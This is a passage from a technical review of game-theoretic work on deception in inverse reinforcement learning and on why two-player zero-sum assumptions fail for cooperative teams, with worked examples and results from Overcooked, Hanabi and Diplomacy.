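For example, if each type attacks the target it values 80 per cent of the time, one attack on X raises the probability that the attacker is type X from 0.5 to 0.8. If both types attack both targets equally often, the probability stays at 0.5.

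The state and the belief together summarise everything about the past that matters for the value of the game. That value $v$ therefore satisfies a recursive equation,

$$v(s,b)=\max_{\pi^A}\min_{\pi^D}\ \mathbb E\big[R(s,a,d,s';\theta)+\gamma\,v(s',b')\big],$$

where $d$ is the defender's action and $R$ the attacker's reward. Each step is a single-stage game whose payoff is the immediate reward plus the value of continuing from the next state and belief. The attacker's policy enters twice, because it determines both what the attacker gains now and what the defender learns.

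In the two-target example, let $b$ be the probability of type X. In the last round the defender guards the likelier target, so $v=\min(b,1-b)$, which is 0.5 when both types are equally likely and 0 when the defender is certain of the type. Substituting this into the first-round equation gives the trade-off above. In games without a last round, the solver starts from any guess for $v$ and applies the equation repeatedly. The estimates converge to the true value when $\gamma$ is below 1.

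The recursion gives the attacker's strategy but not the defender's. To update $b$, the defender would have to know the attacker's policy, which the attacker has no reason to disclose. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute the defender's strategy from an auxiliary game, the dual game, in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps one number for each intent instead of a belief, and updates these numbers using only the observed actions and states. The three-quarters rule in the two-target example also doesn't require knowing the attacker's policy, because it holds either type of attacker to 0.75 whatever the attacker's strategy.

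### Computer networks, a museum and a gallery

Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on simulated attacks on computer networks. An attack graph represents what an attacker can achieve, such as access to a particular machine, and which exploits lead from one achievement to the next. In each round, the attacker picks exploits to attempt and the defender picks exploits to block. An unblocked exploit succeeds with probability 0.8, and each action carries a penalty for the side that takes it. The attacker has one of ten possible intents, and that intent determines how much each achievement is worth to the attacker. For example, one attacker may want payment details, and another may want to reach a computer that controls machinery.

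Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs for each size from six to ten nodes. They compared a defender who learned during play with a baseline defender who had inferred an intent from earlier attacks and played an equilibrium strategy for it. The current attacker generally had a different intent. The attacker earned less on average against the defender who learned during play, which they attribute to the attacker eventually having to stop deceiving and pursue its real goal. But the baseline defender was acting on outdated information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling deception.

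A smaller example of theirs separates the two effects. A thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery in two rounds. For this thief, an unguarded museum is worth $\tfrac23$ and an unguarded gallery $\tfrac13$, and the guard's presence halves either amount. Old records describe a thief with the opposite preference. A guard who trusts them goes to the gallery both times, and the thief takes $\tfrac43$ from the museum. Alternatively, the guard can toss a coin in the first round and then go wherever the thief went. Against this guard, a sincere thief takes $\tfrac12$ on average in the first round and $\tfrac13$ in the second, or $\tfrac56$ in total.

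The thief can do better against this second guard by visiting the gallery first. The thief takes $\tfrac14$ there on average, and the guard then goes to the gallery, so the thief takes $\tfrac23$ from the unguarded museum. The total is $\tfrac{11}{12}$, so the published strategies are not an equilibrium. If the two preferences are equally likely, the equilibrium total is $\tfrac78$, and the guard returns to the thief's first location seven times out of eight. A guard who tossed a coin in both rounds would lose 1. Ignoring the old records therefore reduces the guard's loss by $\tfrac13$, from $\tfrac43$ to 1, and learning during play reduces it by only another $\tfrac18$, to $\tfrac78$.

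### When the informed player wants to be understood

The incentives reverse if both players share the reward. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a human who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't but receives the same payoff. In their example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51, the human's best immediate choice is two staples, worth 1.02. In the optimal solution, though, the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, which tells the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The human therefore also departs from sincere play, but to reveal more about the reward rather than less. Cooperation also simplifies the computation, because the pair can be treated as a single decision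 maker planning both policies, which is impossible when the players are opponents.

### How long concealment can last

The theory behind the competitive model is much older than inverse reinforcement learning. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), it began with reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the early 1960s. Aumann and Maschler asked how an informed player should use a secret when the same game repeats many times.

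Their answer starts from $u(p)$, the average gain per round if the informed player never uses the secret, where $p$ is the probability of the first type. In the two-target game, an attacker who ignores its own type attacks X with probability $1-p$ and gains

$$u(p)=p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when the types are equally likely. The long-run value of the game is the concavification of $u$, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. Since $p(1-p)$ is already concave, revealing information gains nothing in the long run, and the attacker should mix evenly and keep its secret. The price is that half its attacks go to a worthless target. In short games the secret is worth more. The attacker's average gain is 0.5 per round in a one-round game, 0.375 over two rounds and 0.333 over three, and it approaches 0.25 as the game gets longer.

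In other games, the informed player should reveal the secret at once. Suppose only the attacker knows which of two targets contains a trap. The attacker loses 1 by attacking the trapped target while the defender watches it, and nothing otherwise. If the trap is equally likely to be at either target, an attacker who ignores the secret loses 0.25 per round on average. An attacker who always attacks the target without the trap reveals the trap's location immediately but loses nothing.

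*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) shows that this simple pattern holds for a broad class of games whose payoff depends only on long-run behaviour. The informed player can guarantee as much as possible by revealing information only once, at the beginning. The result does not cover the discounted rewards used in non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because discounting makes early rounds affect the total. Aumann and Maschler's strategies are still nearly optimal under discounting if the players are patient enough.

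### Deliberate distortion

Deception can also benefit a demonstrator when the interests of the two sides are not exactly opposed. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader who learns a follower's payoffs from its responses and then commits to the best strategy against them. The follower can respond throughout as if it had another type's payoffs. In one example, rangers patrol two conservation areas and a poacher has one of two types. A poacher of the first type earns 0 by responding truthfully. If this poacher imitates the second type, the rangers patrol the poacher's preferred area less often. The poacher then earns 1, and the rangers' payoff against this poacher falls from 0.5 to 0.

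The rangers can prevent this by shifting their patrols slightly, so that the second type prefers the other area. To keep up the imitation, the first type would then have to attack that area too, where it would lose $\tfrac13$. The rangers lose only 0.005 against the second type by doing this. A leader who expects deception can therefore make it unprofitable, at least in this example, but has to announce in advance how it will respond to each type. The leader algorithm described earlier, which varies its policy to learn a follower's rewards, assumes a logit follower who does not look ahead, so it has no protection against this deception.

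A demonstrator who can't imitate another type may still make its own type harder to infer. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) consider a radar whose opponent sends it signals and infers its operating limits from its responses. The radar chooses responses that exceed those limits as little as possible while making its true limits fit the opponent's model poorly enough to meet a set target. In a simulation over 100 periods, small violations greatly reduced the margin by which the true limits passed the opponent's consistency test. However, this margin doesn't directly measure how badly the opponent would predict the radar's behaviour. The opponent also doesn't know about the masking, and Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of an opponent who knows to future work. The two-target example suggests that this case matters, because a defender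 who expects deception loses less than one who assumes sincerity.

### Computation and the list of possible objectives

Exact solutions are feasible only in small games because the value function is defined over a continuum of beliefs. With ten possible intents, even a grid with probability steps of 0.1 has 92,378 beliefs for every state. Zhang and colleagues instead solve linear programs at selected beliefs and approximate the value between them. Even so, their largest networks had ten nodes, which gave 64 states and 676 actions for each side.

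The leader's problem is also hard. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than $1/n$ of the best achievable payoff when there are $n$ follower types. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of types is fixed.

Both models also require the uninformed side to know all the possible objectives and their probabilities. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) likewise starts from a given set of reward functions, and notes that inverse reinforcement learning normally starts from all possible reward functions. Wrong probabilities are not always a serious problem. In the two-round example, the three-quarters rule limits both types to 0.75, so the defender can use it without knowing which type is more common.

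An objective missing from the defender's list is more dangerous, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Suppose the list contains only attackers who want target X or target Y, but a third type wants Z. If this attacker strikes X and Y a few times, the defender becomes more or less certain about which of the two the attacker values, but never considers Z. If the attacker then strikes Z, that action has probability zero under both listed types, and the update becomes 0/0. A longer list reduces this risk, but each added objective adds a dimension to the belief space over which the defender must solve the game.

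## Why two-player zero-sum assumptions fail for cooperative teams

Teammates have no reason to hide their goals from one another or to look for weaknesses in one another's play. A developer might therefore expect that methods built to withstand an opponent will work at least as well for a team. That expectation relies on four properties of two-player zero-sum games:

1. Equilibria are interchangeable, so a developer can copy player 1 from one archive and player 2 from another.
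2. Every equilibrium has the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the recordings contain.
3. An equilibrium strategy guarantees that value against anyone, so the copy can play with strangers.
4. One reward function, with its sign reversed for player 2, explains both players, so the moves of each are evidence about the rewards of both.

All four can fail in a common-payoff game, even one with only two actions per player.

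### A game with two conventions

Two players choose A or B at the same time. Both receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 if they don't. If both always choose A, or both always choose B, they are at a Nash equilibrium and each earns 1. In a third equilibrium, each player independently chooses A half the time and earns only 0.5 on average.

The two good equilibria are conventions, like driving on the left or on the right. *ConventionPlay* (2026) represents a convention as the set of policies that implement it, and defines two policies as compatible if they earn a high return together. These sets can overlap because an adaptive policy may follow different conventions with different partners.

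If player 1 comes from a team that always chooses A and player 2 from a team that always chooses B, they earn 0. Either player would gain by switching, so this pair of actions is not an equilibrium. The equilibria are therefore not interchangeable. They also do not all have the same value. Players who know the payoffs can easily list the best joint actions, but they still have to decide which one to adopt, as *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) points out.

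*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates the problem in a case study of two language models that choose driving manoeuvres. One, trained on US rules, pulls over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other, trained on Indian rules, pulls over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The case study does not report a test of two models trained on the same country's rules, so some of the failures may have come from the specialised training rather than the conflicting rules.

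### Pooling recordings from different teams

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of games from a team that always chooses A and a team that always chooses B. Cloning each player separately produces two clones that each choose A half the time, independently of the other. Their choices match in only half of games, so they earn 0.5 on average, while both recorded teams earned 1.

The Nash gap doesn't reveal this loss. When one clone chooses A half the time, the other earns 0.5 whatever it does, so neither can gain by deviating alone and exploitability is zero. To do better, both would have to change together. If a share $x$ of the games comes from the A team, with $x$ at least one half, then

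$$\text{value gap}=2x(1-x),\qquad \text{Nash gap}=(2x-1)(1-x).$$

| Share of games from the A team | Clones' average payoff | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.080 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

As the mixture approaches one half, the clones' payoff falls to its minimum while the Nash gap returns to zero. Larger teams lose more, and if five players must all match, clones trained on an evenly mixed archive succeed only once in 16 games.

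Pooling does no such harm in a zero-sum matrix game. Suppose player 1 in the A-or-B game has a third action, C, which earns $\tfrac23$ whatever player 2 does. Always choosing C is then an equilibrium strategy, and so is choosing A a third of the time and B otherwise. A clone from an even mixture of the two chooses C half the time, A a sixth of the time and B a third of the time. It earns

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac16\cdot2=\tfrac23\ \text{ against A},\qquad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot1=\tfrac23\ \text{ against B},$$

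so it still guarantees the game's value. The same holds in every zero-sum matrix game, because the set of equilibria is convex.

Averaging also works in some cooperative tasks. In one game from *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (2024), two agents pick numbers $a_x$ and $a_y$ and receive $-(a_x-a_y)^2$. If one recorded team always picked 1 and another always picked 3, an agent that learns its best reply to its partner's recorded numbers picks their average, 2. Its partner does the same, so their numbers match. This works only because the average of two conventions is also a convention in this game. Averaging would fail for drivers choosing between the left and right sides of the road, because they would collide in the middle. The same paper describes a game in which no dataset centred on the origin, however large, leads such learners to the best outcome.

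### Experiments with mixed recordings

In *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the matching game in which two agents choose left or right. They created three datasets by letting the agents randomise independently. Each agent went right 75 per cent of the time in the favourable dataset and half the time in the neutral one. In the unfavourable dataset, the first agent went right 25 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent.

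| Dataset | Average score in the data | Separate clones | One controller for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.623 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 0.502 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Unfavourable | 0.375 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The clones scored 0 on the unfavourable data because the test made each agent take its most likely action instead of sampling, so the first always went left and the second always went right. The neutral data came from agents who didn't coordinate at all, but cloning each agent separately gives the same result as cloning from an even mixture of two perfect teams, because each agent's action frequencies are the same in both cases.

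Unlike the clones, the single controller learned from recorded rewards, but knowing the rewards is not enough. Another method shared reward estimates during training but gave each agent a separate policy. Its agents coordinated on the neutral data but scored 0 on the unfavourable data. Barde and colleagues suggest that small numerical errors broke the tie in the neutral case. Their own method, MOMA-PPO, learns a simulator from the data and lets the agents practise together in it. It scored 1.00 on all three datasets.

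Another experiment used pooled recordings of expert teams that controlled a robot arm, with one agent for each of its two joints. Some teams had learned to bend the arm clockwise and others counter-clockwise. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the experts score 1, agents trained separately to imitate these recordings scored 1.02 when both saw everything, and 0.76 when each saw only the target and its own joint. Agents that see the whole arm can probably tell from its bend which convention is in use. The restricted view alone does not explain the lower score, since MOMA-PPO reached 0.95 under the same restriction. These averages come from only three training runs, but they suggest that mixed recordings are less harmful when each agent can tell from the current state which convention to follow.

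### Safe play is costly with a partner

In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by playing safe against an equilibrium opponent. In the matching game, a player who chooses A with probability $p$ can guarantee an expected payoff equal to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The safest choice is to mix evenly, which earns 0.5 on average with any partner, even one with whom the player could have earned 1. A player who always chooses A earns 1 with a partner who follows the same convention and 0 with a partner who follows the other. Mixing evenly gives up half the achievable payoff because it treats the partner as an opponent.

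Some teams do not need conventions. Suppose two people pick fruit into a shared basket, and each person's reward is the total picked. Picking as fast as possible is the best choice whatever the other does, so policies cloned from different teams still work well together. This is the dominant-strategy case, for which Bergerault and colleagues could bound the Nash gap by the cloning error. Even here, a good policy doesn't guarantee the team's best payoff, because a lazy partner still lowers the total.

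### Fitting a zero-sum reward to a team

Suppose an analyst watches a team that always chooses A and assumes a zero-sum game. Let $m_{AB}$ again be player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. The recorded play is an equilibrium exactly when

$$m_{AA}\ge m_{BA}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{AB}\ge m_{AA}.$$

The left condition holds because player 1 does not gain by switching to B. Player 2 doesn't gain by switching to B either, so under the zero-sum assumption the analyst must conclude that player 2's switch would not hurt player 1. In fact, it would reduce player 1's payoff from 1 to 0. More recordings cannot correct this error because the zero-sum assumption rules out the true payoffs.

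Good prior knowledge doesn't prevent it. Take the Bayesian method of Lin and colleagues, which returns the feasible rewards closest to the analyst's guess. Even if the analyst guesses player 1's true payoffs exactly and is equally and independently unsure about all four, the method changes them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

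A robot that took player 2's place and optimised the negative of these payoffs would not follow its partner if the partner switched to B. It would keep choosing A, because the inferred reward gives it 0 for a mismatch and $-1$ for a match.

The inference gets worse if the analyst also sees the B team. If (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria of the same zero-sum game, then by interchangeability the mismatches (A, B) and (B, A) are equilibria too, and all four outcomes have the same value. The analyst must then conclude that the players are indifferent among them, although both teams coordinate perfectly in the recordings.

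A common-payoff model avoids this contradiction because the true payoffs satisfy its conditions. However, the analyst needs to know from another source that the players are a team. Even a new player who knew the correct reward could not tell from it which convention to follow.

### When one program controls the whole team

If a single program chooses all of a team's actions, the joint policy is the policy of a single agent, as Bergerault and colleagues note, so one could object that the team doesn't need game theory. In the matching game, a program that clones joint actions from the mixed archive would choose (A, A) half the time and (B, B) the other half, so it would always earn 1. The controller in Barde and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem in the same way.

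This answer is correct when one operator runs every member and the members can share a signal during play. In the matching game, a shared random number agreed in advance is enough. If the members see different things, they may also need to exchange observations. The number of joint actions can also be an obstacle, since five robots with ten actions each have 100,000. A central program also cannot control a human colleague or another company's car.

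### When all recordings follow one convention

A developer could also avoid pooling by training only on teams that choose A. The clones would then earn 1 together, as long as the developer can identify each team's convention. That is easy in the matching game, where every recorded game shows it, but may be harder in longer tasks, where a convention may be a pattern spread over many moves.

Separating the recordings does not prepare the clones for a partner who follows a different convention. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the recorded players would have switched to B if their partner kept choosing it. They never met such a partner, so the recordings don't show the switch. A clone that keeps choosing A with this partner earns 0 over 100 rounds, while the person it copied might have lost only the first round. The data in the crossing game had the same gap, but there a hostile opponent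 had to exploit it, whereas here the clone fails even though its partner wants it to succeed.

### Contests between teams

A football match is zero-sum overall, since one side's win is the other's loss. As Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) explain in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, a team whose members can synchronise their actions can be treated as one player who chooses joint actions, and all the guarantees of two-player zero-sum games still hold. If the members have to randomise separately, the guarantees no longer hold.

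Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced a solution concept for this situation. Several players with identical payoffs face one adversary. They can agree on a plan before play but cannot coordinate their random choices during it. Their best plan solves

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \min_y\ u(x_1,\dots,x_n,y),$$

where $x_i$ is member $i$'s strategy, chosen independently of the others' draws, $y$ is the adversary's and $u$ is each member's payoff. A team-maxmin equilibrium combines such a plan with an adversary strategy so that nobody gains by deviating alone.

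Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, restates their main results. Every such plan is part of an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is better for the team. The second claim has a short proof. In any equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$, the adversary holds the team to the lowest payoff that $x^*$ allows, and no plan has a higher worst case than the team-maxmin plan:

$$u(x^*,y^*)=\min_y u(x^*,y)\le\max_x\min_y u(x,y).$$

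One of Basilico and colleagues' examples amounts to a game in which two attackers each choose one of two gates and a defender guards one. The attackers each earn 1 only if both choose the unguarded gate.

| How the attackers play | Probability of success against the best defence |
|---|---|
| A shared secret coin selects one gate for both | 1/2 |
| Each tosses a separate coin (team-maxmin) | 1/4 |
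| Both always choose gate 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is also a Nash equilibrium when the defender guards gate 1. Neither attacker can gain by moving to gate 2 alone, because success requires both to move.

The attackers therefore need to be unpredictable to the defender but predictable to each other. Training on a single convention doesn't help, because a defender who learns the convention can always block it. Suppose the recordings come from a team that coordinates by flipping a shared secret coin. Separate clones of its members still choose each gate half the time, but independently, so their chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The clones are at the team-maxmin equilibrium, so the Nash gap is zero even though they do worse than the original team. To restore the original chance of success, the programmer would have to clone the joint actions and give the clones a random signal that the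 defender cannot see.

The minimax theorem also fails for attackers who cannot share a signal. They can guarantee only 1/4, but if they learn the defender's probabilities before making their plan, the defender cannot hold them below 1/2. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) calls the largest such difference among games of a given size the defensive gap. The difference arises because averaging two independent plans can produce a correlated one. For example, the attackers need a shared coin to mix evenly between "both at gate 1" and "both at gate 2".

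Basilico and colleagues show that with $k$ teammates and $m$ actions each, a lack of synchronisation can reduce the team's guaranteed payoff by a factor of up to $m^{k-1}$, which is 16 for five attackers and two gates. In their tests on randomly generated games, the average factor was much smaller, levelling off near 1.15 for two teammates and one adversary. Random payoffs probably don't depend much on teammates matching their actions exactly, so this average is a poor guide to tasks that require it.

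In games with several moves, teammates may also need to share what they have seen. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes teams that can only correlate their plans from teams that can also communicate during play. Bridge partners, for example, can agree on a bidding system but cannot show each other their cards. If everyone sees every earlier move, neither correlation nor communication raises the team's payoff, apart from special cases with ties.

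Computing the team's plan is harder too. A linear program finds the best synchronised plan, but its size grows exponentially with the number of teammates. Finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is FNP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is easier, and *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) cites a polynomial-time approximation scheme that also covers adversarial team Markov games. However, it also notes that the worst equilibrium can be far from the team-maxmin one. In the gate game, an algorithm that guarantees only an equilibrium could return the plan that always fails.

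### Zero-sum games with three or more players

The gate game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if the defender's loss from each success equals the attackers' combined gain. Each attacker gets 1/4 in some equilibria and 0 in others, so the game has no unique value. The equilibria are not interchangeable either. If the attackers play their strategies from the equilibrium at gate 1 and the defender plays its strategy from the one at gate 2, the attackers always succeed and the defender would gain by switching. More generally, players in multiplayer games who choose equilibrium strategies independently may not end up at an equilibrium (Zhang, 2020).

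Adding a player can make any game zero-sum. In the matching game, suppose the third player is a bank that pays the other two their rewards and makes no decisions. The three payoffs add up to zero, but the two conventions remain and mismatched players still earn nothing. Reward inference does not become simpler either, because the zero-sum assumption still leaves two reward functions to infer.

*Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, by Farina, Celli and colleagues, contrasts the strong solutions available for two-player zero-sum games, such as the poker program Libratus, with the lack of comparable results for more players. With more players, an equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees its equilibrium payoff. In the gate game, a defender who guards each gate half the time loses an average of 1/4 to each attacker at the team-maxmin equilibrium.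 If both attackers always choose gate 1, the defender loses an average of 1/2 to each. Attackers cloned from a team that always attacks gate 1 would do this without conspiring.

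## Evidence from agents paired with humans and unfamiliar partners

If conventions matter as much in practice as they do in the matching game, agents trained by self-play, or playing with copies of themselves, should score well together and poorly with anyone else. Working with a new partner without practicing together is called zero-shot coordination. Experiments in the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy broadly confirm this prediction. The results conflict on how to fix the problem, because some agents trained without recordings of people have worked better with people than agents that learned from such recordings.

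### Overcooked with a cloned human partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points, so this is a common-payoff game. The five kitchens pose different problems:

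| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they circulate in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them round |

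For each layout, they kept 12 to 17 recorded games between people, split them into two groups and trained a behavioral clone on each. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for people in tests. In preliminary trials, adversarial imitation had produced worse human models than cloning. They then compared self-play agents, agents from a population that trained together, the first clone, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning with that clone as its partner.

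In simulation, the self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the test clone, they struggled to score even as well as the first clone did. The agent that trained with a clone did better than all of these, but not as well as an agent that trained with the test clone.

They then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent, about 20 people per type. Over all five layouts, the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent ($p=0.01$) and the population agent ($p<0.01$). It scored highest in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some layouts, people scored significantly higher with it than with another person. But nobody played with the clone itself, so the evidence that the clone-trained agent is a better partner than a plain imitator comes mainly from simulation.

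The failures seemed to come from mismatched conventions. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually went round in one direction and kept colliding with a person going in the opposite direction until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. The clone-trained agent used both pots.

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the test clone could not do. They also attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor human models. A planning agent did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops when it planned for one clone and was paired with the other.

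Clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one exposes the learner to more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. This exposure is another possible explanation for the results. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely, partly because the population agents also did badly, but that is weak evidence if agents that train together end up playing alike.

### Varied partners instead of human data

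Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, argue that this happens when agents in a population share one reward. For their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 self-play agents separately, each from a different random starting point, and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A final agent then learned the best response to all 96 versions, whose policies were fixed. Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and those saved at different stages of training differ in skill.

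The Fictitious Co-Play agent was tested in its developers' own version of Overcooked, with the same five kinds of layout. In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with the self-play, population or clone-trained agents (all $p<0.001$). The clone-trained agent again beat self-play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, but this result was only just statistically significant ($p=0.047$).

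This is good evidence that an agent can work well with people without human data. It is weaker evidence that human data add little, because the clone-trained agent was trained with a poor human model. That model was trained on about a third as much play per layout as the one Carroll and colleagues used, and it also performed poorly in the two hardest kitchens. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones, but they did not test this.

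The score also mixes skill with compatibility. The table gives average deliveries when the final agent learned from different sets of partners. Simulated games lasted 540 steps.

| Training partners | With a human clone | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| All three versions of each agent | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied architectures | 7.0 | 3.2 |

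An untrained partner is little help, yet the agent delivered 81 per cent as many soups with it as with the clone. Much of the agent's score may therefore come from working alone and getting round an obstructive partner, which most of the layouts allow. Training with half-trained and untrained partners teaches these skills, and leaving those partners out cut the score by more than half. The agent's success with people, who moved rarely in the short games, doesn't show that it had learned their conventions.

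Participants' preferences are a useful second measure. People delivered about as many soups with the population agent as with the clone-trained agent, but preferred the clone-trained one ($p=0.003$). Some participants complained that their partners got stuck until the participants moved out of the way.

A population of self-play agents also does not represent people who want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which ruined the soup. None of its training partners had this preference. The paper therefore argues that the training population should include partners with varied preferences, even when those preferences lower the score. Recordings of people could show which preferences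 are common.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent for a range of conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It was the only one of four agents to beat the average of 3.25 that participants reached with an expert human partner ($p=0.045$), though the margin was narrow and the result covers only one kitchen. Of 5,000 situations the agent met while playing with people there, 2,349 fitted one convention with a probability above one half, and the rest did not clearly fit any single convention.

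### Other-play in Hanabi

Fictitious Co-Play prepares an agent for many conventions, while other-play is meant to avoid conventions that a stranger could not guess. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they receive nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine and receives 1 in training, but two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice because both players can identify it without having met.

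Other-play finds this lever by training each agent with a relabelled version of its partner:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\phi\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where $J$ is the team's expected return and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, such as a reordering of the nine equal levers. A choice that depends on arbitrary labels now fails in most training games. In the matching game with A and B, however, every policy scores exactly 0.5 on this objective, because nothing distinguishes the two actions except their labels. Other-play can't tell a car which side of the road local drivers use, but recordings of those drivers can.

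Hanabi has many such arbitrary choices. Players together lay out cards in order in each of five colours, for up to 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on a limited number of hints about colour or rank. One self-play agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner, trained in a separate run, took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Since the colours are interchangeable, other-play shuffles them separately for each agent in every training game.

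Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them with one another. One addition to the basic method was an auxiliary task in which agents learned to predict which of their cards were playable.

| Training | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
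| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods perform equally well with a familiar partner, so the right-hand column measures compatibility rather than skill. The auxiliary task helped more than other-play did, which suggests that arbitrary colour codes were not the only problem. Other-play also leaves some private codes intact. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that still works however the colours are shuffled. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to use rank hints to mark playable cards, whereas a version based on colour hints is hard to train. Other-play agents may succeed with one another partly because training gives them this shared tendency.

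Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with the two agents, the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three. Both agents score about 24 points when paired with copies of themselves, so most of the difference is probably due to how compatible they are with human partners.

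The human scores also show that tests using only programs can overstate how well an agent plays with people. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people. Neither agent had learned from people, so the experiment can't show whether imitation would have done better. According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier hand-written program designed to play well with people had averaged about 15.

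### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Overcooked and Hanabi are purely cooperative. Diplomacy allows a closer comparison because the same map and rules support both a two-player contest and a seven-player game. Players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and 18 are enough to win. They write their orders at the same time, and in the no-press variant they can't talk. The players' final shares add up to one, so the seven-player game is zero-sum overall. But *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order names the ally's exact move.

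In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA by self-play without any human games. A turn often has more than $10^{20}$ legal actions, so a neural network proposes a short list for each player. DORA looks one turn ahead, computes an approximate equilibrium over these lists and plays it. A second network learns to evaluate positions, with the value of that equilibrium as its training target. To find actions missing from the lists, DORA changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeps the changes that improve the result.

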